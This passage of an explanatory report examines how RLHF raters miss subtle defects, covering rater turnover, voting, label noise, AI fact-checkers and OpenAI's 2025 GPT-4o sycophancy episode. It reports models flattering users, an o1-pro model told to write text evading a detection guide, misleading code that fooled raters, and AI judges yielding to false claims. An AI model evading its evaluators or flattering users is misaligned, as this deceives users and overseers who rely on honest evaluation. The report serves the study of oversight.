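Corrections teach people what a defect looks like, as Milička and colleagues found, but they can also teach people that defects are rare. A company could counter this by giving raters practice sets with many known defects, along with feedback. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback made people more willing to report targets, and this carried over to long stretches in which targets were rare and there was no feedback.

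These experiments used pictures and yes-or-no answers. A rater who has to choose the better of two chatbot answers can't pass both, so a change in criterion probably matters less in comparisons than in pass-or-fail checks. But raters who no longer expect false claims may stop looking for them and choose on style instead.

### A changing pool of raters

A company's pool of raters can improve even if no individual rater learns, as long as the worst raters are dropped. Wen and colleagues first hired 45 people to judge stories and 20 to judge programs. They gave each person ten practice cases and dropped those who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model, which left 35 story judges and 10 program judges. They could do this because they had the correct answers. A company that collects preferences about open-ended advice often doesn't, so it may have to judge its raters by how well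 they agree with one another.

Agreement among raters can be a poor guide to whether they are right, because raters who are all fooled by an answer in the same way agree perfectly. Disagreement at least shows that a pair is difficult. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels on 56.1 percent of pairs, when guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers who had built that dataset agreed with their raters on about 63 percent.

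Majority voting has a similar weakness, because it makes a wrong answer more likely to be accepted when most people would miss the error. Suppose five people judge a wrong answer independently, each with the same chance of accepting it. On one version of the story task, Wen and colleagues measured that chance as 41 percent before RLHF and 65 percent afterward. Voting would lower the chance of acceptance to 33 percent before RLHF but raise it to 77 percent afterward. Voting worked for Russell and colleagues because the five participants relied on different clues, so the others outvoted the one who failed on o1-pro.

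Raters also get tired. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of machine-written news, reports that people's performance declined after about 30 items. The evidence is weak because the paper's counts are inconsistent. It reports 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, or about two each, but also a median of 12 per person. Participants also couldn't distinguish machine-written news from human-written news, so their performance had little room to decline.

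Turnover would matter more over a long period, because people who leave take what they have learned with them. In the learning model, turnover adds to the forgetting rate *d*. If 5 percent of raters leave each round and their replacements can't yet catch the hidden defect, *d* rises from 0.02 to 0.07, and the long-run share of outputs with the defect rises from 0.8 to 2.8 percent. If written instructions pass on four fifths of what the departing raters knew, the share is 1.2 percent.

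None of these experiments followed a company's preference raters from one round of training to the next, so they can't show how fast a real pool of raters turns over or whether it gets better at catching the defects it used to miss.

A company might not notice if its raters got worse. Wu trained reward models on a public set of preferences after swapping some of the labels at random. With 10 percent swapped, the models' accuracy on new pairs fell by less than one percentage point. But swapping about a sixth of the labels halved the average gap between a small reward model's scores for better and worse answers, and swapping a third halved it in a larger model. Swapping the labels on the 30 percent of pairs that were hardest to tell apart removed nearly all of the signal. Tired or misled raters may also make the most mistakes on those pairs.

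### Instructions and help from AI

Written instructions can preserve what raters learn, but a policy may be able to exploit them. Russell and colleagues paid their five frequent chatbot users to list the clues they looked for, turned the lists into a guide, and had GPT-4o use it to identify machine-written articles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, the guide raised its catch rate from 42 to 78 percent and its false alarm rate from 2 to about 11 percent.

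The researchers then gave the same guide to o1-pro and told it to write articles that would escape a reader who followed the guide. GPT-4o caught only 3 percent of these, even with the guide. The majority vote of the five people still caught all of them, because they noticed things the guide had not covered or o1-pro had failed to hide. Instructions that stay the same are a static detector, even if experienced people wrote them. RLHF can find the gaps in them without giving the policy the instructions, because the answers that get through are rewarded.

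AI systems can also look for errors directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a model with web access that checks the factual claims in chatbot answers. People who independently assessed the same claims agreed with the model 75 percent of the time. OpenAI's staff examined the disagreements and found that the model tended to identify more real errors than the people had. This supports using AI to check facts, but it doesn't show how much raters improve when they can see an AI's findings.

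Wen and colleagues list several ways to help raters, including written critiques by a second model, automatically generated test cases, and debates between models. They note that researchers had rarely tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors. Their own results are a reason to do so. A tool that examines a model's internal activity had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the programs that had misled the raters.

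AI judges have weaknesses of their own. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between answers, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false claim in 4 to 33 percent of cases. When an experimenter correctly named a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the models gave in far more often, at a median rate of 91 percent among the 13 that Wu tested properly. A company that replaced its raters with such judges would avoid some human blind spots but introduce new ones.

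### How OpenAI corrected the flattering update

OpenAI learned from a defect that its users had rewarded in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Its checks had given conflicting results before the launch. The following details come from OpenAI's account and from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

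| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Good | None of those required for release measured flattery |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users liked the update and were more likely to return each day | It measured approval, which flattery can increase |
| Safety tests | No result that blocked the launch | They focused mainly on harm by malicious users |
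| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that something was off | Managers gave more weight to the users' response |

The two accounts disagree about how clearly the experts identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged flattery and that some were more worried about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the model validated users with over-the-top language, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the flattery. If the second account is right, people at OpenAI had caught the defect before launch, and the company failed in how it used their judgment.

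OpenAI had also known about this kind of defect. It had recently listed flattery as a behavior for ChatGPT to avoid, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not part of the release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for flattery in 2022.

Correction was fast at first and then slow:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
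| Late March | OpenAI releases an earlier update, which also flatters users |
| April 24–25 | The April update reaches all users, and many soon complain |
| April 27 | OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| April 28 | OpenAI begins a return to the March version, which takes about 24 hours |
| May 2 | OpenAI explains the failure and announces changes to its release process |
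| August 7 | OpenAI releases GPT-5, which it has trained specifically to flatter less |

The company responded to the April update in about three days. But as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out, it went back to a version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too flattering. It did so partly to keep that version's gains in mathematics and coding. More than four months passed between the March release and the new default model that replaced it. Altman and other leaders had received the first strange emails in March, some from users who believed that ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them.

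#### What changed afterward

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and planned to give more to users' long-term satisfaction. It later promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

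The new test for flattery removes only one known blind spot. Letting testers' doubts block a launch could also stop defects that nobody can measure yet, but only if managers will act on a vague warning when users seem happy.

OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers for flattery and used the score as part of the training reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, the flattery score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early trials with real users, flattery in the fast model's answers was 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users. If OpenAI used the same scoring method for both the training reward and the tests, some of the measured improvement could come from flattery that the method fails to recognize.

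Outside evidence supports an improvement in a related area, detecting mental health problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at this than GPT-4o, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. For an update in October, OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts and added new sets of test conversations. It reported 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of its standards in conversations about mental health.

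Users' preferences had not changed in the same way. Some complained that GPT-5 was colder and felt they had lost a friend. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that October that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.
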